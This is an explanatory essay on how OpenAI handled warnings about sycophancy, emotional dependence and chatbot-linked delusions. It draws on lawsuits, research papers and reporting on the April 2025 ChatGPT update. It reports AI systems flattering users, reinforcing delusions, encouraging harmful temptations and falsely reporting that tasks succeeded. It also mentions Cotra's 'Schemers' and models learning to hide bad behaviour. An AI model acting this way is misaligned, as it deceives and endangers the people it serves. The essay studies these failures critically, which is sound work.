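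In June 2026, Florida became the first American state to sue OpenAI. On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits. The states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that people would trust it and use it more, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). They want courts to order changes to ChatGPT and to impose penalties.

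These eight suits mainly rely on consumer protection law. Their central charge, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, is that OpenAI called its products safe when they were not. Most of the examples involve violence, suicide, delusions or bad medical advice. The states use dependence to explain these harms, citing the chatbot's flattery and imitation of emotion as evidence that OpenAI worked to make users dependent. The complaints cite whistleblowers and others inside the company on what OpenAI knew. A chatbot designed to be pleasant may make people dependent without anyone intending it, so the states will need documents to prove intent.

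OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that "no system can be perfect", according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The protections include parental controls and reminders to take a break. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, reports that the company also said teenagers average less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and that nearly nine in ten of those who use it do so for learning, information, skills or productivity.

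Those figures are reassuring about the typical teenager but provide little evidence about dependence, which OpenAI's research found to be concentrated among a small number of heavy users. If 99 teenagers spend 10 minutes a day on ChatGPT and one spends eight hours, the average is still under 15 minutes. Someone who uses it for homework may also use it for company, as Raine did.

### When emotional reliance became a routine test

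On October 27, 2025, OpenAI announced that it was adding emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for future models. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) defines the worrying cases as those where a user may be exclusively attached to the model at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations. OpenAI reported soon afterwards that it had included the new test in its safety review of GPT-5.1 before release.

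The test uses more than 1,000 difficult conversations, and an automated grader decides whether each reply follows OpenAI's policy. A good reply to a user who prefers the chatbot to real people is friendly but encourages contact with others. OpenAI also asked clinicians to compare replies from the new GPT-5 with replies from GPT-4o, and they found 42% fewer bad replies from GPT-5. Across this and the related mental health topics, the clinicians agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. The new model's near-perfect score on the automated test therefore depends on a standard that experts often disagree about.

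Before this, OpenAI had written that GPT-5 was better at avoiding unhealthy emotional reliance. That may well have been true, but OpenAI later confirmed that it had launched the model without the new test.

OpenAI's staff had warned of the risk by 2020, so the first of the five steps from warning to release had happened. The second step appears to have failed when OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022. The company had a rule about adult content for outside developers, but there is no sign that it listed dependence as a risk of its own chatbot. By August 2024 the GPT-4o system card included the risk, but the third step failed because OpenAI had no finished test.

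The answer is less clear from March 2025. By then OpenAI had published the automated checks from its study with MIT, and it could have run them on conversations from its A/B tests before each update. The checks would have shown whether a new version used more pet names or expressed more affection. But the study had not established which of these behaviours were harmful, so OpenAI would have struggled to decide which results justified delaying a release. It could still have investigated any sharp rise in these behaviours.

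The October announcement gives no score that would block a release, so the fifth step remains uncertain. The test also has a gap. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the MIT lab that worked on the 2024 study later tested the newer model in simulated mental health crises. The lab found that the model was much improved but still did poorly when users said they felt addicted to chatbots.

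## Sycophancy and the ChatGPT update of April 2025

Sycophancy is much easier to test for than emotional dependence, and by 2023 researchers had published ready-made tests. OpenAI still released its April 2025 ChatGPT update without running one.

### How training on approval produces flattery

Developers train chatbots partly on what people think of the chatbots' answers. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), paid workers compare answers to the same request and choose the one they prefer. A second program, called a preference model or reward model, learns from these choices to predict which answers people will like. Developers use its scores as one of the reward signals when they train the chatbot.

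The preference model learns whatever the workers reward, including things they didn't mean to reward. A worker who can't tell which of two answers is correct may choose the more agreeable one. If this happens often enough, the model gives agreeable answers slightly higher scores, and the chatbot becomes more agreeable.

Suppose a user asks whether to spend her savings on a cafe that serves soggy cereal. The accurate answer is that few people would pay for this and that she should try a market stall first. The flattering answer calls the idea bold and original. The developer gives each answer a main reward for being correct and helpful, and a thumbs-up reward based on how users are predicted to vote.

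| Answer | Main reward | Thumbs-up reward | Total if thumbs-up counts for 30% | Total if thumbs-up counts for 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.69 | 0.72 |

If the thumbs-up reward has weight *w* and the main reward has weight 1 − *w*, the accurate answer scores 0.8 − 0.3*w* and the flattering one scores 0.6 + 0.3*w*. The flattering answer scores higher when *w* is above one third, so an engineer who made the seemingly modest change of raising the weight from 30% to 40% would reverse the result.

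Training can amplify a lead as small as 0.04, as *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows mathematically. In the simplest version of the paper's model, all flattering answers get one score and all accurate answers get another. Training then multiplies the odds of a flattering answer by *e*^(*βd*), where *e* is about 2.72, *d* is the flattering answer's lead, and *β* measures how hard the engineers push for high scores. If the chatbot gave the flattering answer 20% of the time before this training, a lead of 0.04 would raise that to 27% with a *β* of 10 and to 65% with a *β* of 50.

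By the same formula, approval training can reduce flattery if accurate answers score higher. It has little effect on a model that almost never flatters, because there is almost nothing to amplify. In their experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that agreeing with a user's false belief often earned the higher score. They propose a penalty for agreement just large enough to stop training from making the model more sycophantic. Their paper helps explain what happened with the ChatGPT update, but it appeared ten months afterward, so it was not one of the warnings.

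### From an essay to a test

The idea behind the formula is older. In a September 2021 essay, *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*, the researcher Ajeya Cotra asked readers to imagine an eight-year-old who has inherited a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it. The candidates include Saints, who want to help; Sycophants, who do whatever makes the child happy in the short term; and Schemers, who want the company's wealth and power for themselves. The child can't design an interview that reliably distinguishes them. Cotra argued that people who train powerful AI by rating its behaviour would be in a similar position, and might end up with a model that would "single-mindedly pursue human approval".

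Cotra identified the cause well, but the essay's examples were very different from a chatbot praising a cafe. One was an AI financial adviser that put customers' money into Ponzi schemes because the returns looked high. Another was a biotechnology model that secretly released germs so it could quickly develop the cure. A tester at OpenAI would have found it very hard to write a test for flattery from this essay alone.

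In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, used language models to write a test for sycophancy. In each question, a user gives a short biography or states a view, for instance on politics or philosophy, and then asks the model to choose between several answers. A sycophantic model picks the answer that this user would like. The researchers found sycophancy in models trained on human feedback, and more of it in larger models. The test was artificial, since few people introduce themselves to a chatbot with a biography.

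Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five chatbots, including OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with more ordinary requests. In one test, they asked for comments on an argument, a poem or a solution to a maths problem. The chatbots praised the same text more when told that the user liked it or had written it, and criticised it more when told that the user disliked it.

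In another test, a user responded to the chatbot's answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3, an Anthropic model, wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer at the start, accuracy fell by up to 27%. Meta's Llama 2 had the largest drop, and GPT-4 was affected least. The chatbots also analysed famous poems without correcting users who named the wrong poet, although they could name the right one when asked.

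The researchers then looked for the cause in 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared for Anthropic. They had GPT-4 label each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, and estimated how much each feature affected people's choices. Whether an answer matched the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which one people chose. People also favoured truthful answers, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, but the cafe example shows that even a modest preference can be enough to cause sycophancy.

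Sharma and colleagues also report that the preference model behind Claude 2 scored a sycophantic answer above a truthful one 95% of the time. That figure overstates the problem, because each sycophantic answer was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts, while the truthful ones were corrections without explanation. When the correction explained the user's mistake, the preference model usually scored it above the sycophantic answer, although for the most difficult misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

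Human approval is probably not the only cause. Claude 2 showed some sycophancy before its reinforcement learning, and two kinds of sycophancy decreased when the researchers used its preference model to choose among answers. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 versions of openly available models at different stages of training. The base models, which had learned only from text, rarely abandoned an answer because the user objected, while every version with later training did so at least sometimes. That later training includes imitating good answers as well as earning approval, so the comparison does not show that approval alone was responsible.

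Sharma and colleagues gave strong warning of the kind of harm that the April 2025 update caused. They described it, tested OpenAI's own models for it, and put their test questions online a year and a half before the release. They could not say how many people it would harm or how badly, but a developer could have run the test without knowing that.

### A warning about thumbs-up votes

A more specific warning came in November 2024, five months before the update. Sharma and colleagues had studied the choices of paid workers, but developers were becoming interested in training models directly on users' votes, which cost nothing to collect. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested such training with a small open model and simulated users.

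In one of the study's four settings, users told the chatbot about a harmful temptation, such as taking drugs, and gave a thumbs-up if it encouraged them to give in. The chatbot had been through safety training and behaved well at first, but within a few rounds it learned to encourage them. In another, it learned to tell users that it had booked their tickets when the booking had failed, because users could not see the error and rewarded the good news.

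The researchers then made 2% of the therapy users easily led and the rest sensible. The chatbot learned to recognise the 2% from clues about their character and encouraged only them, while giving everyone else proper advice, so an average over all users would look fine. When the researchers ran existing sycophancy tests on the manipulative models, scores often rose little or not at all.

The study showed what can happen but did not estimate how often it does. Its users were language models, and the researchers had planted clues about gullibility in the conversations, which made the vulnerable users easier to find. But the method was close to what OpenAI was about to do. OpenAI wrote that its April update had added "an additional reward signal based on user feedback", meaning thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. It is not known whether anyone who approved that change had read the paper.

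### How the update reached users

By the spring of 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, included the instruction "don't be sycophantic" (Georgetown Law, *Tech Brief*, 2025). OpenAI acknowledged that its staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while".

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that engineers prepared many candidates for the April update and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. OpenAI then gave these to some users in an A/B test. Four employees said that users preferred the answers of one candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

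The A/B test results were weaker evidence than they seemed, because OpenAI had trained the new model partly to earn thumbs-up votes and then used those votes as one of the test's measures. Good results on that measure showed that the training had worked, but not whether the answers were better for users. People may also have liked HH for its fresher data and better memory.

The Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, tried HH before the release and thought something seemed wrong with it. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team found that it went too far in prolonging conversations and in validating users with exaggerated language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

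In OpenAI's milder account, some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was "slightly off", but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing because some testers were more concerned about tone and style. The two accounts are hard to reconcile if the Slack channel existed before the release and its members used the word "sycophancy". The testers may instead have complained about gushing language, which the reporters, or the employees looking back, called sycophancy. OpenAI has not published the messages, which would settle the matter.

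On either account, the managers knew that experienced testers had misgivings. The update had good scores, and they chose to release it despite what OpenAI calls "subjective flags". OpenAI later wrote that this was "the wrong call".

OpenAI released the update over two days, April 24 and 25. Altman announced that it had "improved both intelligence and personality". Users complained right away about the flattery. Some examples were funny, but Georgetown Law also cites a user who told ChatGPT about stopping medication and hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied that it was proud of the user "for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully". In the same months, some users developed delusions during long conversations with ChatGPT, though many of these conversations began before the update.

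Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday, April 28, it began to restore an earlier version, which took about a day. The company noticed and withdrew a bad update within five days, which is fast for a product that 500 million people used each week.

Withdrawing HH removed the worst of the problem, but the earlier version, GG, from late March, was also sycophantic. Altman had said that "the last couple of" updates made ChatGPT too sycophantic and annoying. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not want to go back further than GG because it was better at mathematics, science and coding.

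### Did several harmless changes combine?

OpenAI has offered two explanations that would make its mistake easier to forgive. One is that changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data may together have made the model sycophantic, though each had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI called this an "early assessment". It also wrote that the changes had weakened its main reward, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

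The cafe example shows how this could happen. Suppose that better memory lets the chatbot mention the user's past successes, which raises the flattering answer's thumbs-up reward from 0.9 to 1.0. If OpenAI gives no weight to thumbs-up votes, the accurate answer still wins by 0.8 to 0.6. If OpenAI gives votes a weight of 30% but does not improve memory, the accurate answer wins by 0.71 to 0.69. With both changes, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.71, a problem that an engineer who tested each change separately would not have found.

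The explanation is therefore plausible, although OpenAI has published no measurements to support it. The company says memory made sycophancy worse in some cases but that it has no evidence of a broad effect. Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a simpler explanation. They write that OpenAI's staff examined what went into HH and concluded that they had given too much weight to conversations users liked. OpenAI gave a similar explanation in its first, shorter account, where it admitted it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

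Even if the changes did combine in this way, that would excuse the engineers' surprise but not the lack of a test. OpenAI combined the changes into one model, HH, before the final checks. A sycophancy test on HH would have measured their combined effect without anyone having to predict how they would interact. The Model Behavior team examined HH and noticed that something was wrong.

### Was personal use new?

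OpenAI's other explanation is that people had only recently begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. The company wrote that it "didn't see as much" of this even a year earlier and had not made it a primary focus.

Such personal use had probably grown along with ChatGPT's total use, and the company deserves some allowance for that. A flattering answer does more damage when the question is about medication than when it is about a poem. But OpenAI's staff had argued in 2020 about people who confided in Replika, and its study of emotional use had collected data from thousands of ChatGPT users in late 2024. The company also said it was already testing how its models answered questions about suicide and health. It was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress, so it could not easily tell how much personal use there was.

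The explanation also matters less for sycophancy than for dependence. A chatbot that praises a bad business plan can cost someone their savings even if they never mention their feelings. Sharma and colleagues had found sycophancy in chatbots' comments on arguments and maths solutions, which are ordinary uses. OpenAI therefore had good reason to test for it even if nobody had asked ChatGPT for personal advice.

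### Which steps failed

The first of the five steps from warning to release had clearly happened by 2023. The second had happened in part. OpenAI had listed sycophancy among the behaviours its models should avoid, but not among the harms that could block a launch.

The third step failed. OpenAI said it had no "specific deployment evaluations tracking sycophancy". It was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance and mirroring (imitating the user), and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries its staff were already working on sycophancy tests. In the meantime, it could have used an existing test. Anthropic had built one in 2022, and the questions from Perez and colleagues and from Sharma and colleagues are available online. Because OpenAI had no such test, it also could not take the fourth step, which was to run one on HH.

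A borrowed test might not have been enough, because questions that check whether a chatbot gives way when challenged could easily have missed HH's main fault, excessive praise. Williams and colleagues had also shown that standard tests can miss a model that manipulates only a few users. But HH flattered people so openly that users noticed almost immediately. Testers would have had a good chance of finding the problem by asking it to comment on mediocre poems with and without the words "I wrote this".

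OpenAI would also have needed to choose the right comparison. Comparing HH only with GG would have shown how much more sycophantic HH was, but not that GG was already too sycophantic. OpenAI would have done better to compare HH with several older versions as well, or to set a fixed limit on sycophancy.

The fifth step failed too. The Model Behavior team's trial was a pre-release test in the broad sense, and its result was bad, but OpenAI had no rule that such a result should stop a launch. HH's sycophancy was therefore not entirely untested. OpenAI had not measured it, but the team whose job was to notice such problems had noticed something wrong, and managers gave more weight to the users' votes.

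### What OpenAI changed

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, along with the blocking rule and volunteer trials described earlier. It also said it would give more weight to expert testers and explain even small updates publicly. In July 2025, Georgetown Law pointed out that OpenAI had published few technical details of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone outside the company to verify them.

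The first promise produced visible results in August, when the GPT-5 system card reported the large improvements over GPT-4o described earlier. OpenAI also wrote in the card that it had used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. This is a sensible way to reduce flattery, but it makes the test results harder to interpret. If the same grader, or a similar one, was used in both training and testing, the model may have learned to avoid what that grader recognises as flattery. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a critical review of the launch, raises the worry that such training may eventually produce subtler flattery that people don't notice, but still describes the reduction in obvious flattery as a large improvement. Cotra had raised a similar concern in 2021, writing that penalising a model for bad behaviour might teach it to hide the behaviour better.

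OpenAI also seems to have kept its promise to explain small updates. It had not announced the changes in the April 2025 update in any detail, because it expected them to be subtle. But in August 2026 it published a card for an update to ChatGPT's default models, comparing the updated models with the May and June versions of their predecessor.

That card's table of contents lists tests for forbidden content, mental health, emotional reliance, self-harm, hallucination and several other risks, but has no entry for sycophancy. OpenAI may run a sycophancy test privately, and a test for emotional reliance may detect some flattery. But outsiders can't tell from this card whether the August models flatter users more or less than earlier ones did.

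The August release also shows how OpenAI now handles a bad result. OpenAI tested the new GPT-5.6 Sol in simulated conversations about self-harm that it had deliberately made difficult. It reports that 90.1% of the model's replies followed its policy, compared with 96.7% for the model it replaced, so the share of replies that broke the policy tripled from 3.3% to 9.9%. The company released the model because it had seen no increase in bad replies in its trial with real users, and said it would investigate why the two results differed.

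OpenAI had promised to block launches over such concerns, yet it appears to have made the same choice as in April 2025. It had better evidence from users this time, because it looked for bad replies in the trial, whereas in April 2025 it had looked at votes and usage. But conversations about self-harm are rare, so a trial can easily miss an increase in bad replies to them. OpenAI did not publish how many such conversations the trial included, so outsiders cannot judge whether the decision was reasonable.

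### Sycophancy in 2026

Sycophancy remains common. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, sent 60 messages to each of 102 models from 17 companies, including the leading models of September 2026. Each message described a decision, such as how to invest some money, and which way the user was leaning. All 102 models gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Sycophancy has shown no significant trend since 2024.

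This does not necessarily contradict the improvement that OpenAI reported for GPT-5, because the tests were different and a model can do well on one measure of sycophancy and badly on another. OpenAI tested its own product with messages likely to provoke flattery, while Conlon and Schwardmann mainly counted arguments about everyday economic decisions, across the whole market. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) found five ways of measuring sycophancy in the research, none of which involved asking people whether they perceived a reply as sycophantic.

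Progress can also reverse from one version to the next. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) reports average sycophancy scores of 1.43 for Google's Gemini 2.0 models, 1.83 for Gemini 2.5 and 1.48 for Gemini 3.0. The increase from 2.0 to 2.5 was small by the usual statistical standards and mostly limited to certain topics and models, but it was too large to be chance. A developer that had tested only Gemini 2.0 would have been wrong to assume that 2.5 was at least as good.

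It is less clear how much harm ordinary sycophancy does. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 1,500 people to make ten decisions each and to say beforehand which way they were leaning. Before deciding, some talked to a normal chatbot, some to one instructed to be more sycophantic, and some to none. If flattery strengthens people's existing leanings, talking to a chatbot should have moved those who leaned in opposite directions further apart.

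With the normal chatbot, people's views ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together, although it gave 63% more arguments for each person's leaning than against it. Apparently people learned something from the opposing arguments and partly discounted the flattery. When a decision had a correct answer, their accuracy improved slightly. Conlon and Schwardmann also asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82% expected the chatbot to move people's views further apart.

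The more sycophantic chatbot did not drive people apart either, but it removed nearly all of the benefit. Participants found it slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the normal one. This is encouraging because it suggests companies have little to gain by making their chatbots flatter people even more.

These results are averages from short conversations about decisions the researchers chose. If 2% of the participants had been as easily led as the vulnerable users in the simulation by Williams and colleagues, that would have been only 30 people, and the average could have hidden serious harm to them. The experiment also didn't include anyone who spent weeks discussing a theory with a chatbot that kept calling it brilliant.

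## What the warnings missed, and warnings that did not come true

Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old father in Toronto with no psychiatric history, began by discussing thought experiments with ChatGPT and came to believe he had discovered a world-changing mathematical formula. He kept asking whether the formula was real, and according to Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues, ChatGPT told him more than fifty times that it was. When he asked whether ChatGPT was just hyping him up, it answered that it was reflecting the "scope, coherence, and originality" of his work.

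Delusions that develop in long conversations with chatbots are the best evidence that some harm from generative AI was unforeseen. Few people had predicted that a chatbot would help an apparently healthy man form a false belief and then argue against his doubts.

### The emails of March 2025 and the fifty cases

In March 2025, people emailed Sam Altman to say that ChatGPT understood them and was shedding light on mysteries of the universe. Altman asked a few colleagues to look into it. Jason Kwon was referring to these emails when he spoke of "new behaviour we hadn't seen before".

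Hill and Valentino-DeVries later found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. ChatGPT told a young woman in Maine that she could contact spirits from another dimension, and an accountant in New York that his reality was a computer simulation.

Fifty cases don't show how common such crises are, or whether ChatGPT caused them. Among hundreds of millions of users, some will lose touch with reality in any given month whatever software they use, and they may well talk to a chatbot about it. Brooks's case is more informative than most because the log contains both his doubts and ChatGPT's answers, but nobody can know what he would have come to believe without ChatGPT.

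Research on "AI psychosis" is still thin. Petrova (2026) reports in *AI and mental health* that Danish researchers searched thousands of patient records and found cases where chatbots had reinforced false beliefs. Such records contain only what staff happened to write down. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found seven articles on "AI psychosis", six of them conceptual.

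Kwon's statement is believable as an account of what OpenAI had noticed. But the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress, so it had little chance of noticing anything until users wrote in. Its safeguards also had a gap. OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that its first protections had concentrated on acute self-harm. It gave the example of a user who has not slept for two nights, feels invincible and announces that he can drive around the clock. A psychiatrist would recognise possible mania, a state of abnormally high mood and energy, but OpenAI said ChatGPT might fail to detect the danger and could subtly encourage him by responding with curiosity.

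### Østergaard's question

In August 2023 the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard asked in an editorial in *Schizophrenia Bulletin* whether chatbots would generate delusions in people prone to psychosis, a loss of contact with reality that can include delusions and hallucinations. In one of his invented examples, a person stays up all night with a chatbot, develops a hypothesis for carbon reduction that will save the planet, and emails it to Al Gore. In another, someone concludes that the chatbot is sending them a personal message that they are not allowed to reveal.

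The first example closely resembles what happened to Brooks, whom ChatGPT advised to contact national security agencies about his formula. The editorial identified the kind of harm and the kind of system, but not how many people it would affect. It appeared after the first version of ChatGPT was released, but 19 months before the emails to Altman. Kwon may well be right that OpenAI hadn't seen this behaviour, but a psychiatrist had already described it in print.

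Østergaard wrote the 2023 editorial after trying ChatGPT and having a "gut feeling" that it could be risky for such people, according to Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*. A later editorial, *Chatbots and delusions*, describes the 2023 concern as "merely based on speculation". Østergaard is now personally quite certain that chatbots can cause delusions, but adds that this opinion is uninteresting until somebody tests it.

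A psychiatrist's hunch justified a few days of testing, though not withdrawing ChatGPT, and the test was easy to design. A tester could write messages in the voice of someone with a developing delusion and ask psychiatrists to grade the replies. Researchers later did roughly this. Psychiatric News' *ChatGPT unwittingly reinforces users’ psychotic ideations* reports a study from March 2026 in which every version of ChatGPT tested gave inappropriate or partly inappropriate replies at a rate the researchers considered unacceptable for a clinical setting. The scoping review's only experimental study, by Yeung and colleagues, found that chatbots were especially likely to reinforce delusions that users expressed indirectly. A tester who used only blatant examples would therefore have underestimated the problem.

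Østergaard's warning was about people prone to psychosis, so it missed people like Brooks, who had no psychiatric history. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that, according to some studies, 5% to 15% of people are prone to delusional thinking, and many of them presumably have no diagnosis. Under the rule in *Hughes*, the harm was of the same kind even if it reached people Østergaard did not have in mind.

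### Radios don't answer

*AI psychosis is not a new threat* (Carlbring and Andersson, 2025) argues that chatbot-related delusions are hardly new, because people with psychosis have long worked the technology of their time into their delusions. Patients have believed that radio, television or websites were sending them messages.

But Carlbring and Andersson accept that chatbots differ from books and films in one important way, because chatbots converse. In *Characterizing the spiral*, Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026) go further and suggest that a chatbot may help construct the delusion. They propose that three chatbot behaviours combine: adopting the user's language, producing endless material tailored to the user, and agreeing without checking the facts. Their framework is a hypothesis that still needs testing.

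In an earlier review of reported cases that Morrin worked on, the people had clear delusions but no sign of the hallucinations or disordered thinking typical of a lasting illness such as schizophrenia (Managed Healthcare Executive, 2025). This is some evidence that the harm was new, although cases drawn from the press may leave out symptoms that a journalist did not ask about.

Brooks's case shows why it matters that a chatbot can converse. A man who thinks the radio is talking about him can ask a friend, who will probably tell him that it isn't. Brooks often asked the chatbot itself, and his questions were sensible, but each answer gave him more apparent evidence for his belief.

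Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) explain in *Technological folie à deux* how such a conversation could escalate. The title refers to a psychiatric condition in which two people share and reinforce a delusion. Suppose a user mentions that colleagues seem to be whispering about her. The chatbot, which has learned to please people, agrees that this sounds suspicious. Partly because the chatbot seems knowledgeable and neutral, she becomes more confident and states her suspicion more strongly. The chatbot bases its next reply on the conversation, which now includes her message, so that reply is likely to be more suspicious too.

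The researchers tested this with two copies of GPT-4o-mini, one playing a user and the other a chatbot. They varied the user's paranoia and had the pair exchange ten rounds of messages about an awkward event at work. In 300 conversations, paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other.

This is weaker evidence for the mechanism than it might appear. The researchers told the chatbot to play one of six characters, some of which encouraged paranoia, because they thought a long conversation might produce such characters by itself, but they did not show that it does. The simulated user was also a language model, which may be easier or harder to influence than a person. Dohnány and colleagues acknowledge that the simulation can show little about human thinking. Two of the psychiatrists among them report seeing similar patterns in patients at their own clinics, which is a reason to take the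 idea seriously but does not establish a cause.

### Scale, memory and length

Chatbots of 2025 differed from earlier ones in how many people used them, how much they remembered and how long people talked to them. Some of these differences were easier for OpenAI to foresee than others.

The scale of use is the best candidate for something the warnings missed. In 2020, when OpenAI's staff argued about Replika, nobody could have known that hundreds of millions of people would soon use a chatbot every week. A reaction that affects one user in 100,000 would go unnoticed in a small app, but would affect 8,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million users. This is a good excuse for the first release, but a much weaker one for the 2025 updates, because by then OpenAI knew how many users it had.

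The effect of ChatGPT's memory is harder to judge, because no public evidence shows whether it mattered a lot or hardly at all. By 2025, ChatGPT could carry details from one conversation into another, so an idea a user developed on Monday could influence its replies on Friday. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o had warned in 2024 that memory might make people dependent, but did not address what it might do to their beliefs.

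Longer conversations are riskier partly because they contain more replies. If each reply independently had a 1% chance of endorsing a user's delusion, a conversation with ten replies would have about a 10% chance of containing at least one endorsement, and a conversation with 300 replies would have a 95% chance. Real replies are not independent, and if Dohnány and colleagues are right, one bad reply makes the next more likely.

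The safeguards can also weaken during long conversations. OpenAI said in August 2025 that ChatGPT may correctly suggest a hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but after many messages may give an answer that its training should have prevented. The company said it had "learned over time" that this happens.

The risks of long conversations could have been recognized sooner. The Bing chatbot declared its love to a columnist during an extended conversation in February 2023, and Microsoft quickly limited each conversation to five exchanges. Safety researchers also knew that they could get past a model's safeguards with a series of small steps, each harmless by itself. Managed Healthcare Executive compares this method with the way delusions develop in conversations with chatbots. The researchers had not sufficiently considered that a sincere user might take the same steps unintentionally.

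Harmful patterns that develop over a long conversation remain difficult to detect. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that GPT-5 handled mental health questions well but could not pick up such patterns. OpenAI partly disputed this, saying it had made meaningful improvements. In a post on recognising context in sensitive conversations, OpenAI calls spotting risks that only become clear over time "a difficult, long-term challenge". The work described in the post covers self-harm and harm to others, so that work could still miss a user with a harmless-looking theory about mathematics.

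### How many users a trial needs

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a single week, and 0.15% showed heightened attachment. With 800 million weekly users, those percentages represent 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

The estimates are rough. OpenAI warns that its detection system flags some people wrongly, and compares the system to a medical test for a rare disease. If one person in 10,000 has the disease and a test is right 99% of the time, it will flag about 100 healthy people for every sick one. Some of the people OpenAI flagged correctly would have been ill even without ChatGPT. The sample also dates from after GPT-5's release in August, so the share could have been higher that spring, when the default model was more flattering.

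Still, the estimates give an idea of how large a trial would have to be. If each user has a 0.07% chance of showing these signs in a given week, the chance that none of *n* users does is 0.9993^*n*, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 4,280. A week-long trial with roughly 4,300 randomly chosen users therefore has a 95% chance of including at least one case. For heightened attachment, about 2,000 users would be enough. If half the people flagged for psychosis or mania are false alarms, the trial needs about 8,600 users to have the same chance of including a genuine case.

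OpenAI has not published the size of its A/B test for the April 2025 update, but 4,300 people would be a small test for a product like ChatGPT, so the test probably included somebody in trouble. It would not have recorded that trouble, because it measured votes and return visits. A user who believed that ChatGPT had helped him make a great discovery might well have given it a thumbs-up and come back every day, which would have counted in the update's favour.

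One case would not have been enough to blame the update. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a new version had doubled the rate, from 0.07% to 0.14%, OpenAI would need about 34,000 users with the new version and as many with the old one. That is a lot of people for a university study but less than one in 10,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users. Running the trial for long enough would be harder than finding enough users, because delusions may take weeks to develop. A trial of a few days could miss a harmful effect however many people took part.

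### 378 issues in the research literature

If OpenAI should have noticed Østergaard's editorial, it should presumably have noticed the many other warnings of the same quality. Hagendorff (2024), in *Mapping the Ethics of Generative AI*, reviewed 179 papers published since 2021 and found 378 separate ethical issues in 19 areas, ranging from bias and copyright to the end of humanity. That number of issues is close to the 400 warnings in the invented example earlier.

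The comparison is not exact, because some of the 378 issues are recommendations, such as greater openness by companies, rather than warnings. Fairness was by far the most discussed area. "Interaction risks" came sixth and included excessive trust in human-like chatbots, effects on mental well-being and the replacement of human contact. The literature had therefore covered the broad area that includes companion dependency and the ELIZA effect, but phrases like "effects on mental well-being" are far too general to write a test from.

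Hagendorff also thought that many of the warnings lacked evidence. Claims came to seem well established because so many papers repeated them, each citing earlier papers. For example, many papers said that language models could help people create dangerous germs, but Hagendorff traced this claim to a handful of experiments, which did not show that the models helped more than an ordinary search engine.

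This is a useful criticism of how people counted risks, and it means that a developer could not simply rank the risks by how many papers mentioned them. It doesn't show that the warnings were false, because a claim without evidence can still be true. It is also limited to the evidence at the start of 2024, and models have become far more capable since.

The review is a poor record of what people foresaw before any particular release. Hagendorff searched in late 2023, after ChatGPT and Stable Diffusion had come out, and counted issues without dating them. The search included only the first 25 or 50 results for each query. It also excluded books, policy papers and messages from editors, so Østergaard's editorial would probably not have qualified. Some of the most useful warnings may have been in such sources.

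### 499 incidents

Another approach is to start with the harms and count how many had surprised people. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) examined 499 incidents from two public databases and recorded who suffered each harm and what had gone wrong. An incident could have several causes. The most common was malicious use, which contributed to 198 incidents (40%). They found only six (about 1%) in which a developer had failed to anticipate a plausible use of its system.

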